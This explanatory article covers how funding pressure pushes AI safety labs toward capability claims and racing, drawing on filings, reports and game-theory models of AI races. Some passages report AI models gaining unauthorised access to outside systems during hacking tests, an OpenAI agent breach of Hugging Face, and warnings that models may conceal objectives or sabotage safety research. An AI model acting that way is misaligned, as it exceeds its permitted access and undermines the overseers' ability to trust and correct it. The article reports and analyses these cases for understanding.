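# Funding pressure at AI safety labs: promising capabilities to funders while trying not to speed up the race

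## Safety labs, their funders and the fear of a race

A safety lab is an organisation whose stated founding purpose is to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Some only study the problem. Others build and sell AI models, and two of these, OpenAI and Anthropic, compete to make the world's most capable models. All safety labs depend on other people's money. Investors, customers and donors can try out a more capable model and put a price on it, but often the only result of good safety work is that an accident doesn't happen. A lab therefore has a reason to promise its funders capabilities, meaning what an AI system can do rather than how safely it does it. These promises may push rival developers to hurry, which many founders of safety labs feared.

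The fear of a race stems from an unsolved technical problem called alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, even when it is more capable than the people checking it. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, wrote in a post that Fortune (2025) reported, "No lab has a solution to AI alignment today." If he is right, anything that brings much stronger systems sooner leaves researchers less time to solve the problem.

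### Three kinds of safety lab

The frontier means the most capable models at a given time, and also the companies that build them. OpenAI, which opened in 2015 as a nonprofit, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, are both frontier companies. Google is also a frontier company, but it is not a safety lab, because its founders set out to build a search engine.

A smaller group of research companies takes investors' money but has no product to sell. The best known is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started with two colleagues in 2024. At the launch, they announced that the company would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability.

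The remaining safety labs are nonprofits. They study how models behave, devise ways of controlling them, or test other developers' models for dangerous abilities. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of them, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant and investigated a breach by OpenAI's AI agents of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. These nonprofits need researchers and some computing power but do not have to train a frontier model.

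Staying small can limit a lab's safety research. When OpenAI announced support for outside alignment researchers, it argued that some alignment research depends on frontier models and a great deal of computing power, and that independent researchers often find such work difficult. OpenAI already has both, so the argument serves its interests. Safety-minded people also commonly build frontier models for this reason, and that decision makes it much harder for them to find enough money.

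### What frontier work costs

Developers train a language model by having it repeatedly predict text while a program adjusts the billions of numbers that make up the model. This takes thousands of specialised chips running at once. Larger models trained on more data have generally been more capable, so a company that wants to stay at the frontier keeps buying more compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Richard Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* (2026) that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, led the effort at OpenAI to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. Researchers also need chips for experiments before a big training run, and answering each customer question afterwards takes more compute.

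Anthropic's finances give an idea of the sums now involved. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from the company's stock market filing that it had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion of it, and had committed to pay roughly $800 billion for compute. The cash would cover about a sixth of those commitments, and Mowshowitz expects the company to need still more compute. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic raised over $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

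Grants are far smaller than these sums. Anthropic's compute commitments are about 22,000 times Redwood's grant. Even a very optimistic view of future giving does not close the gap. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites an estimate that the valuations of the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended philanthropy across all causes. Even if donors spent all of this money on Anthropic's existing compute commitments, they would need more than twenty-one years to cover them.

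Raising this much money from donors is hard for reasons besides the amount. An investor who puts up a billion dollars hopes to get more back, and can borrow or raise money against that prospect. A donor gets no money back and has other causes to fund, such as malaria nets. Donors who worry about AI may also doubt that building a stronger model is a safety project at all.

### What each funder can ask for

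A donation carries the fewest obligations. The donor may attach conditions or decline to give again, but owns nothing in return. A grant is more restrictive, because it pays for stated work over a stated period. The funder usually expects reports and decides at the end whether to renew. A lab with a single large funder must constantly consider that decision, and one remedy is to have several funders. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured over $30 million of commitments in 2025 from backers including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as it announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

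Occasionally a grant gives the funder formal power at a lab. In 2017 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made its largest grant yet to OpenAI, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board. Ben Hoffman (2017), in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, wrote that the funder did not think OpenAI was short of money but seemed to think Karnofsky could be a good influence there.

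Equity is a share in the ownership of a company, so its holder profits when the company becomes more valuable. A large investor normally also bargains for votes, regular information and perhaps a board seat, though a founder with enough other offers can refuse some of these terms. Anthropic describes a class of non-voting stock in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, and says this stock belongs mainly to "strategic business partners".

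Amazon can keep considerable influence over Anthropic without voting rights. Between 2023 and 2025, the cloud company, which rents out computing power, invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Those notes are now becoming nonvoting stock, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon's quarterly report also lists a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute, and an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more. A lab that relies on its investor for both money and computing power cannot easily displease that investor without putting its compute supply at risk.

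Investors can also write their interests into a contract. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI kept Microsoft from benefiting from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The two companies therefore had to agree on what would count as reaching AGI. Leaked documents described in *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) put the threshold at $100 billion in profits. Fletcher and Khan point out that such a threshold can reward both parties for delay and vagueness about what the technology can do.

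Customers have no votes or board seats, but most can switch to a rival within weeks. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which was disappointing compared with its earlier growth. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's, though seasonal habits may also have played a part. If he is right, a frontier company's revenue growth slows almost immediately when it falls slightly behind.

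Public shares add many small owners, who are legally entitled to disclosure. Anthropic makes the unusual disclosure that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Each ordinary share carries one vote, but the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust without a financial stake elects most of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Outside shareholders therefore cannot simply vote for more profit, but they can sell their shares, and a falling share price makes the next round of capital more expensive and reduces the value of the staff's shares.

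Charitable money can also depend on the success of AI companies. According to Pollard, Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, about $112 billion at the price of the first share sale. Some of that money may one day pay for independent safety research, and the amount will depend on how well Anthropic does. Coefficient Giving has had a related problem with its own investments. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving passes the benefit to the Against Malaria Foundation so that its AI policy grants stay independent of any stake in the companies the policy would affect.

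### Race dynamics

Race dynamics is the pressure on each developer to move faster and spend less on safety because rivals may get there first. Suppose two labs would each like another six months to test a new model. Each would wait if it were sure the other would too. But neither can be sure, and waiting alone means losing customers and perhaps the lead, so both release early. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes Amanda Askell and colleagues, who in 2019 described a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, in which all the developers would be better off if they could cooperate but each believes it is in its own interest to defect.

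A race can start even if nobody is reckless. Hoffman imagined a team that skips some safety steps because it fears a rival will release something dangerous first. The rival has more reason to trust itself than to trust the team, so it speeds up too when it sees the team rushing.

Felstead allows that competing companies may find some profit in safety when customers want it or when the companies fear costly regulation, but he thinks a fierce enough race distorts how they weigh those benefits. OpenAI's leaders saw the danger early. In the company's Charter, they worried that developers who were close to AGI might race each other and leave too little time to make it safe.

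### The OpenAI failure mode

The OpenAI failure mode is shorthand for a pattern that critics see in OpenAI's history and fear in other safety labs. It has four steps:

1. People found an organisation to make advanced AI safe.
2. They decide that the work requires frontier models, and so more capital than donors will give.
3. To justify the capital, they build more capable models and show them to investors and customers.
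4. Rivals see the results, raise money of their own and speed up, which leaves everyone less time for safety.

The last step leads back to the second, because faster rivals make it more expensive to stay at the frontier.

Critics made parts of this argument before OpenAI had investors to satisfy. In *Should AI Be Open?*, published days after OpenAI launched in December 2015, Scott Alexander objected to the lab's plan to share its research widely. He granted that the plan made sense if AI progressed slowly and stayed easy to control, because sharing would prevent any single owner from using AI to dominate everyone else. But if progress came suddenly, he argued, the most careless person with access would be the first to take the risk.

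Hoffman came closer two years later. He argued that DeepMind, the London company that then led the field, had enough of a lead to stop and check its work until OpenAI became a credible competitor. In his view, donors who wanted to reduce the danger had therefore increased it. He was less sure of this than his title suggests. He thought it more likely that neither company was yet working on anything relevant to superintelligence, in which case the harm lay in drawing money, attention and talent away from alignment research. His account lacks step three because OpenAI was still a nonprofit funded by donations. Even so, Jack Clark (2018), then its strategy and communications director, told a congressional hearing that much of its research was about pushing the frontiers of AI capabilities.

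The commercial version of the argument concerns the years after ChatGPT's release. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the *Harvard Law Review*, dates Silicon Valley's race to the chatbot's debut in November 2022 and notes that Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI within a few months. The order of events fits step four, though it cannot show what rivals would have done without ChatGPT. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, expects that the people who launched ChatGPT told themselves somebody else would do it if they did not, and the most likely alternative was another group of researchers who also said they were working for safety. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he thinks people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power.

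By November 2026, critics were also accusing Anthropic of racing. The day before its share sale, they published a statement saying that the company warns of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, "yet races to build it first" (quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week.

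Within one fortnight in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a call for a global slowdown, released a new flagship model and filed to sell shares to the public, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026). Some critics read this as hypocrisy. Anthropic's answer is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. Mowshowitz quotes this answer in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and calls it an excuse. It may be sincere, but it is also very convenient for a company with $800 billion of compute to pay for. A safety lab may need to promise its funders a great deal to get the money to work on the systems that worry it, but delivering on those promises may help to bring those systems about before anyone has learned how to make them safe.

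## Why funding rewards claims about capabilities

Funders can check in several ways whether a lab's models are getting more capable. Developers publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, so anyone can compare a new model with last year's or with a rival's. Investors can watch a demonstration or use the product themselves. They can also look at revenue, since customers don't keep paying for a model that fails at their work.

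Progress on safety is harder to see than progress on capabilities, especially when the aim is to prevent a rare disaster. Suppose a lab's safeguards cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% a year to 1%. An investor who watches for five years has about a 95% chance of seeing no accident with the safeguards and about a 90% chance without them, so a lab that skipped the work would usually have the same clean record.

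Some safety work produces visible results. Researchers publish papers, and outside testers can count how often a model helps with a request it should refuse. A funder can learn from these counts how the current model behaves under test conditions, but they are weaker evidence about the more capable, not-yet-built models that many founders of safety labs worry about most.

### Paying for the task that shows

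In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analysed what happens when an employer pays a worker to do several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Their leading example was a dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests covered.

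Opponents of performance pay for teachers can be right even if teachers respond to it as supporters hope, because a worker has limited attention and a higher reward for one task draws attention away from the others. Workers can also raise their measured performance without doing better work. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave her geography classes test answers to improve her performance rating.

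In their model, the worker chooses an amount of effort for each task, written together as t. The effort costs the worker C(t) and brings the employer a benefit of B(t). The employer can't observe t directly and sees only signals that reflect effort but also contain random noise. Pay rises with each signal at a rate that the employer sets, and α is the list of those rates. The best contract makes this expression as large as possible:

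B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

Here r is the worker's dislike of risk and Σ describes the noise in the signals. The last term is the extra pay the worker wants because noisy measurement makes their income unpredictable. The employer must also allow for the worker choosing whatever t is best for the worker under the contract.

An employer who can't measure a task well will therefore tie little pay to it. But a large bonus for a well-measured task would draw the worker away from the poorly measured one, so the employer should keep that bonus small too. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when good measures exist for part of the work. They also find that an employer does better to split the work, giving one worker the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another worker the rest.

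Funders could separate AI safety research from commercial work by paying for it at organisations that sell nothing, but this works only for research that doesn't need a frontier model.

The problem is worse in AI funding than in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where the employer wants both tasks done and designs the contract accordingly. An investor in an AI company may care about safety only as far as an accident would reduce the value of the shares. No single investor designs the whole arrangement, either. One who offered a lab steady money without expecting growth would be competing with others who expected growth and offered more.

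### An illustration with ten units of effort

A small model shows how far this pressure can move a lab whose leaders still believe in its purpose. The numbers are invented. The lab has 10 units of effort and divides them between capability work, c, and safety work, s. Its mission is worth √(c·s), so it needs some of each: a harmless system that can't do anything is worth nothing to the mission, and neither is a powerful one with no safety work behind it. Funding adds c + θs, where θ (theta) is how well funders see safety. At θ = 1 they see it as clearly as they see capabilities, and at θ = 0 they don't see it at all. The lab chooses the split that makes the total as large as possible:

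√(c·s) + c + θs

If the lab had no need of funding, it would split its effort 5 and 5. The same is true at θ = 1, because funding then comes to 10 whatever the lab does. When θ is lower, each unit moved from safety to capabilities brings in an extra 1 − θ of funding. The lab keeps moving effort until the next small shift would cost the mission as much as it gains in funding, which happens at

c = 5 + 5(1 − θ) / √(1 + (1 − θ)²)

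| How well funders see safety (θ) | Capability work (c) | Safety work (s) | Value to the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

When funders can't see safety at all, the lab cuts its safety work by about 70%, even though its leaders value the mission as much as before. The first cuts do the least damage to the mission. Moving from an even split to 6 and 4 lowers the mission's value by only 2%, and at θ = 0 it brings in a full unit of funding. Moving from 8 and 2 to 9 and 1 lowers the mission's value by a quarter. Mission drift, in which whatever funders reward gradually replaces an organisation's founding purpose, can happen this way. Leaders can accept a series of small compromises that each look reasonable compared with the one before.

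The model leaves out a lot. Staff who care about safety may refuse to work on a rushed release, or leave, and a lab that needs them has to consider that. Customers who pay for reliability raise θ, perhaps by a lot. Some work also counts as both safety and capabilities work, since training an AI system to follow instructions accurately makes it safer and more useful.

The model's most important omission is that funding increases a lab's total effort. The best split in this model doesn't depend on the lab's size, so a lab that grows from 10 units to 100 would do nearly 15 units of safety work even at θ = 0, about three times what it did when it had 10 units and split them evenly. A defender of a frontier company could fairly say that funding has increased safety research, but the lab would also be doing about 85 units of capability work. Whether it has made things safer depends on whether the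 safety work required grows with capabilities, and the people who worry most about AI generally think it does.

### Depending on funders, one round at a time

The worked example gives funding a fixed weight, but some labs need money much more than others. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the main work of resource dependence theory, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that outsiders gain power over an organisation by controlling something it can't do without. That power is greater when the resource matters more, when the supplier is free to give it to someone else, and when the organisation has few alternatives. A frontier company is in a weak position in all three respects. It can't train a model without compute, and only a few companies can supply enough. If funding counts twice as much in the example and funders can't see safety, the best split moves from 8.5 and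 1.5 to about 9.5 and 0.5.

Anthropic has reduced its dependence on any one supplier of money or compute by finding more of them. *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that at least 100 venture capital firms have invested in the company and that none seems to own more than 5%. Anthropic also buys compute from SpaceX, for up to $120.5 billion through 2029, despite public quarrels with its owner, Elon Musk. Having many suppliers protects Anthropic from the demands of any one of them, but less so from demands they share. If all its investors judge it by its growth, turning to a different one won't relieve that pressure.

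Investors also tend to provide money in stages. They buy some shares now, watch what the company does, and then decide whether to buy more and at what price. This limits their losses if the company fails, but it means the company needs something new to show every year or so. A better model can be ready in that time, but research on how to control systems that don't yet exist may have no clear result for much longer.

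In spring 2023, Anthropic was seeking $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion (AIwire, 2023). Three years later, it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*). The new valuation was about 235 times the earlier one, and investors who buy at the higher price need a much larger business to earn a return. Investors sometimes make part of their funding conditional on results. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, of which $30 billion depended on performance targets.

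Staged funding could favour safety instead of capabilities. A funder who cared about safety could demand evidence of it at each round, and would have more influence than one who had handed over all the money at the start. However, it is hard to find evidence of safety that such a funder could check.

### What Anthropic told investors in 2023

The news site TechCrunch obtained the pitch deck that Anthropic was using to raise money in spring 2023. Anthropic wanted as much as $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. It planned a frontier model, provisionally named "Claude-Next", that would be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day and would require a billion dollars of spending over 18 months. Anthropic estimated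 that training the model would take about 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

Anthropic also wrote in the deck, in passages that AIwire reproduced, that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" and that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". An investor who believed this had a reason to hurry, because the chance to own part of a winner would soon be gone. The same prediction alarmed safety-minded readers, because a company that had presented itself as a careful alternative to OpenAI was asking for money to win a race.

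A kinder reading is that "anyone" meant new companies, and Anthropic hoped to leave them behind while only keeping pace with OpenAI. That would fit better with a wish not to push the frontier forward. It's a strained reading of a plan to take on OpenAI, although investors and founders often describe the same plan in different terms. TechCrunch also chose which lines to publish, and probably chose striking ones, so the extracts are poor evidence of how much the deck said about safety.

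"Ten times more capable" is an odd claim for investors to price because capability, unlike spending or computing steps, has no agreed scale on which one model is ten times another. The phrase gives investors a sense of how large the improvement would be without committing Anthropic to any result they could later check.

Events so far have not supported the deck's prediction about the race. Companies that train the best models have continued to overtake one another. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put Anthropic ahead of its American rivals but warned that the lead could be fleeting and that one company was unlikely to take the whole market. The lead did slip during the next quarter. The prediction concerned the cycles after 2026, however, so it is too early for a final judgment.

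### What it told the stock market in 2026

By the time Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026, its spending had far exceeded the billion-dollar plan. Garfinkle reports that in the first half of that year Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on compute for model research and development alone. That was nearly 30 times the rate it had planned for Claude-Next, and about 60% of its revenue of $16.29 billion. It also spent over $3 billion on marketing.

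Anthropic also makes large promises in the filing, writing of an "age of miracles" and suggesting uses that range from shorter queues at the motor vehicle office to a possible cure for cancer. But Mowshowitz identifies the core of its plan for making money as "closing the loop", Anthropic's phrase for recursive self-improvement, in which models help make the next models. In 2023, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models would get too far ahead for rivals to catch up. It now tells them that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement, which is also one of the developments that safety researchers fear most.

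Anthropic admits that this may create a conflict. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company says its success depends largely on developing the best frontier intelligence, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. Anthropic is describing a pressure close to the one in the worked example, and is itself subject to it.

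The passage is from a risk factors section of about 69,800 words, more than four times as long as the one in Meta's filing. Anthropic reports there that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and changed settings. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

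Anthropic also warns about the plan to have AI build AI. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. Anthropic warns that if those models were misaligned, they could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Nolan also quotes its concern that, as models get better at concealing their objectives, its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". In the terms of the worked example, θ could fall even for people inside the lab. Investors would then be relying on a company that had become less able to tell how safe its models were.

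Readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had been frank. Mills called the filing unusually candid, which it was compared with other companies' filings. Mowshowitz compared it with how Anthropic normally talks, and thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He noticed that the filing only briefly mentions existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or future. Nolan recalls that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and Anthropic's language for investors is mild compared with that estimate.

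The law explains some of this. A company that sells shares has to warn buyers about things that could lower their value, and it risks lawsuits if it leaves out something important. These warnings cover harm to everyone else mainly as a cost to the company, through damages, lost customers or new regulation. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) makes this complaint and calls for AI companies to publish a second prospectus about the risks to the public.

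Such a document would need an agreed way to measure public harm and benefit, but Anthropic currently has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society, according to experts cited in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026). Shareholders can compare its revenue with OpenAI's to the nearest hundred million dollars, but they have no comparable measure for safety.

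The website for the share sale suggests what Anthropic expected buyers to look for. Its investor presentation had eleven parts, including one on "frontier and safety research" together and three on individual business customers. The financial highlights began with revenue and included a count of more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over a year.

### Safety as a selling point

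The best reply to the whole argument rests on those customers. If businesses want safe models and pay more for them, funders can see safety in the sales figures, and θ is not low. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Amodei told Fortune. An insurer or a drug company that builds a model into its work loses money when the model invents a fact or leaks a file, so it has good reason to prefer a supplier known for being careful.

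Fortune credits Anthropic's emphasis on trust and caution with helping it win over big companies, and Axios attributes its lead in June 2026 largely to its early focus on business customers. It is hard to know how much of this success came from safety, because businesses also buy a model for how well it does their work. Anthropic's growth slowed when its models fell behind OpenAI's, even though it had a reputation for caution.

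Customers have more reason to pay for protection against errors and leaks, which harm them directly, than for safeguards that stop a model from helping somebody else build a weapon. They may even find those safeguards a nuisance. In September 2026, shortly before its filing, Anthropic advertised that its new models would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This may have been a real improvement, since blocking a doctor's ordinary question protects no one. But customers can count interruptions more easily than they or investors can count the attacks a safeguard prevents.

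That week, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop a customer's task. So commercial pressure doesn't always produce the more appealing message, even from a company preparing its own share sale.

In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the research group's chief AI scientist, argues that Anthropic has concentrated too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from present technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have used its chatbot, Claude, in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data. In her view, Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. If she is right, Anthropic has given less attention than its advertising implied even to the kind of safety that customers could check.

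Khlaaf and Amodei are partly talking about different things. Work on reliability can help with catastrophic risk, because a model that does what its user asks is a better starting point than one that doesn't. But a model can be dependable in an office for years and still behave badly in a situation that nobody tested. Shareholders have a stake in preventing such failures, since a disaster could destroy the company, but they can't lose more than the value of their shares. Anthropic itself warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident, so most of the loss could fall on people who never bought anything from the company.

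Anthropic has also lost business by being cautious. It refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

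Investors can also be uneasy. Marc Benioff, whose company Salesforce has invested in Anthropic through its venture arm, clashed with Amodei over his warnings about job losses. In June, Axios suggested that Anthropic's duty to the public could lead some investors to discount its shares. The record share sale in November still went ahead, so any discount was small enough that plenty of investors still bought.

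### Whether warnings advertise power

Some critics think the warnings are part of the pitch. They call this "doom marketing", which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes as hyping products as so good that they're bad. A carmaker would lose sales if it warned of its brakes failing, but an AI company that warns of its models becoming too powerful to control is also telling buyers that the models are very powerful.

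Anthropic gave the critics a good example in June 2026, when it called for a slowdown three days after filing confidentially to go public. "When AI Builds Itself", a paper from its research institute, reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that a typical engineer was producing about eight times as much each day as in 2024, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Anthropic offered these figures as part of its case for slowing down, but they would have worked equally well as marketing. The slowdown depended on other developers agreeing and on some means of enforcement, so Anthropic gave up nothing by proposing it.

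The S-1 fits poorly with the theory that frightening claims are marketing. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic was trying to sound as normal as it could. If fear sold shares, the company would have had good reason to open with its most frightening claims, in its strongest language. Its lawyers' wish to avoid lawsuits explains much of the long list of risks, whatever the founders believe. Frightening claims probably help with some audiences, such as engineers looking for important work or governments deciding whom to consult, and put off others, such as pension funds.

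A warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. Someone who believes that AI will soon build more capable AI has reason both to be afraid and to buy shares in the company closest to doing it, and can act on both. A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its statements. By that standard, the quarrel with the US government is the best evidence that Anthropic's caution is more than a sales pitch, because Anthropic lost a major customer and still refused to lift its limits on what the government could do with the models. But those limits did not require Anthropic to build the models any more slowly.

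## How one lab's progress and promises can speed up its rivals

Rivals see the same benchmark scores and leaked pitch decks as investors, and may speed up in response. Researchers can't measure this effect directly because they can't observe how the past decade would have gone without OpenAI or Anthropic, so they have studied it mostly with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose.

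### A race in which caution costs speed

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability c, which falls at random between 0 and μ (mu), with every value equally likely.
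2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first and wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s. With probability 1 − s it causes a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards its rivals. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it loses has high enmity in this sense, even if it doesn't dislike its rivals.

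The size of μ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, a weak team can overtake a much stronger one by dropping its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability. The strongest team then wins, and its safety level is

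s = Δ / e

where Δ (delta) is its lead over the second team. If Δ/e comes to more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

If two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.6, the stronger team leads by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves an even chance of disaster. If it chose 0.8 instead, its score would be only 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, and the weaker team could beat that with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning would then be worth about 0.5 to the weaker team, compared with 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for losing, so it would cut its precautions and overtake. When the leader chooses 0.5, the weaker team would have to go below 0.2 to win. Winning would then be worth no more to it than losing, which is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it stays behind. The leader wins, but it has given up half its safety to discourage a rival. If its lead were only 0.15, it would give up three quarters.

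When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose s = μ/(en). When each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). In both cases, s is also capped at 1. The table shows the overall chance of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
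|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 44% | 66% | 59% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. An extra team increases it when the teams know everyone's capabilities or no one's. When each team knows only its own, an extra team increases the danger if skill matters little, but can reduce it if skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.6, for instance, a third team lowers the chance of disaster from 5.3% to 4.2%.

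Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know no one's capabilities, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues state strongly in their summary that more information increases the danger, but their formulas don't always show this. In the first row of the table, teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. With maximum enmity and μ = 2, they are less safe, with a 42% risk of disaster compared with 33%.

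These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The assumption that precautions slow a team down is common, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may be at a competitive disadvantage. Less realistically, the teams choose only once, so none of them can pause and see whether the others do the same.

### What a funding pitch could change

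Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss investors, so applying their model to fundraising is an inference. In the model, a pitch that made AI sound proportionally more valuable to everyone would change nothing, but one that made first place sound much better than second would raise enmity. Anthropic's 2023 deck did the latter by predicting that the leaders would get too far ahead for others to catch up. If rivals believed the prediction and enmity in the worked case rose from 0.6 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.5 to 0.3.

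Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the prize a term of its own. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of them all, but an earlier finish improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize. A lab will accept another month of delay only if that month reduces the accumulated danger by at least

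N·r + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is how much they discount the future each month, κ (kappa) is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs and Gan's baseline numbers, this hurdle is 8.3% a month. It would be 0.25% if one rule bound all the labs, because one of them would win the prize whatever their common speed. Doubling the prize in Gan's formula raises the racing hurdle to about 10.8%, which is enough to push the labs to the maximum research effort the model allows. Both models therefore support the worry about talking up the prize, as long as rivals believe the claims.

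A pitch may also persuade other investors to back new competitors. In the table, adding a third team raises the danger from 48% to 59% when capabilities are public. In Gan's model, going from two labs to three shortens the dangerous period from 27.7 months to 18 but raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. Gan took the three-lab figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. If each newcomer adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as others join, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated.

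If a pitch reveals how advanced a lab is, rivals who learn that they are far behind may give up, while rivals who learn that they are close may cut corners on safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the Armstrong model by letting luck affect who wins. In the extended model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost guarantees winning.

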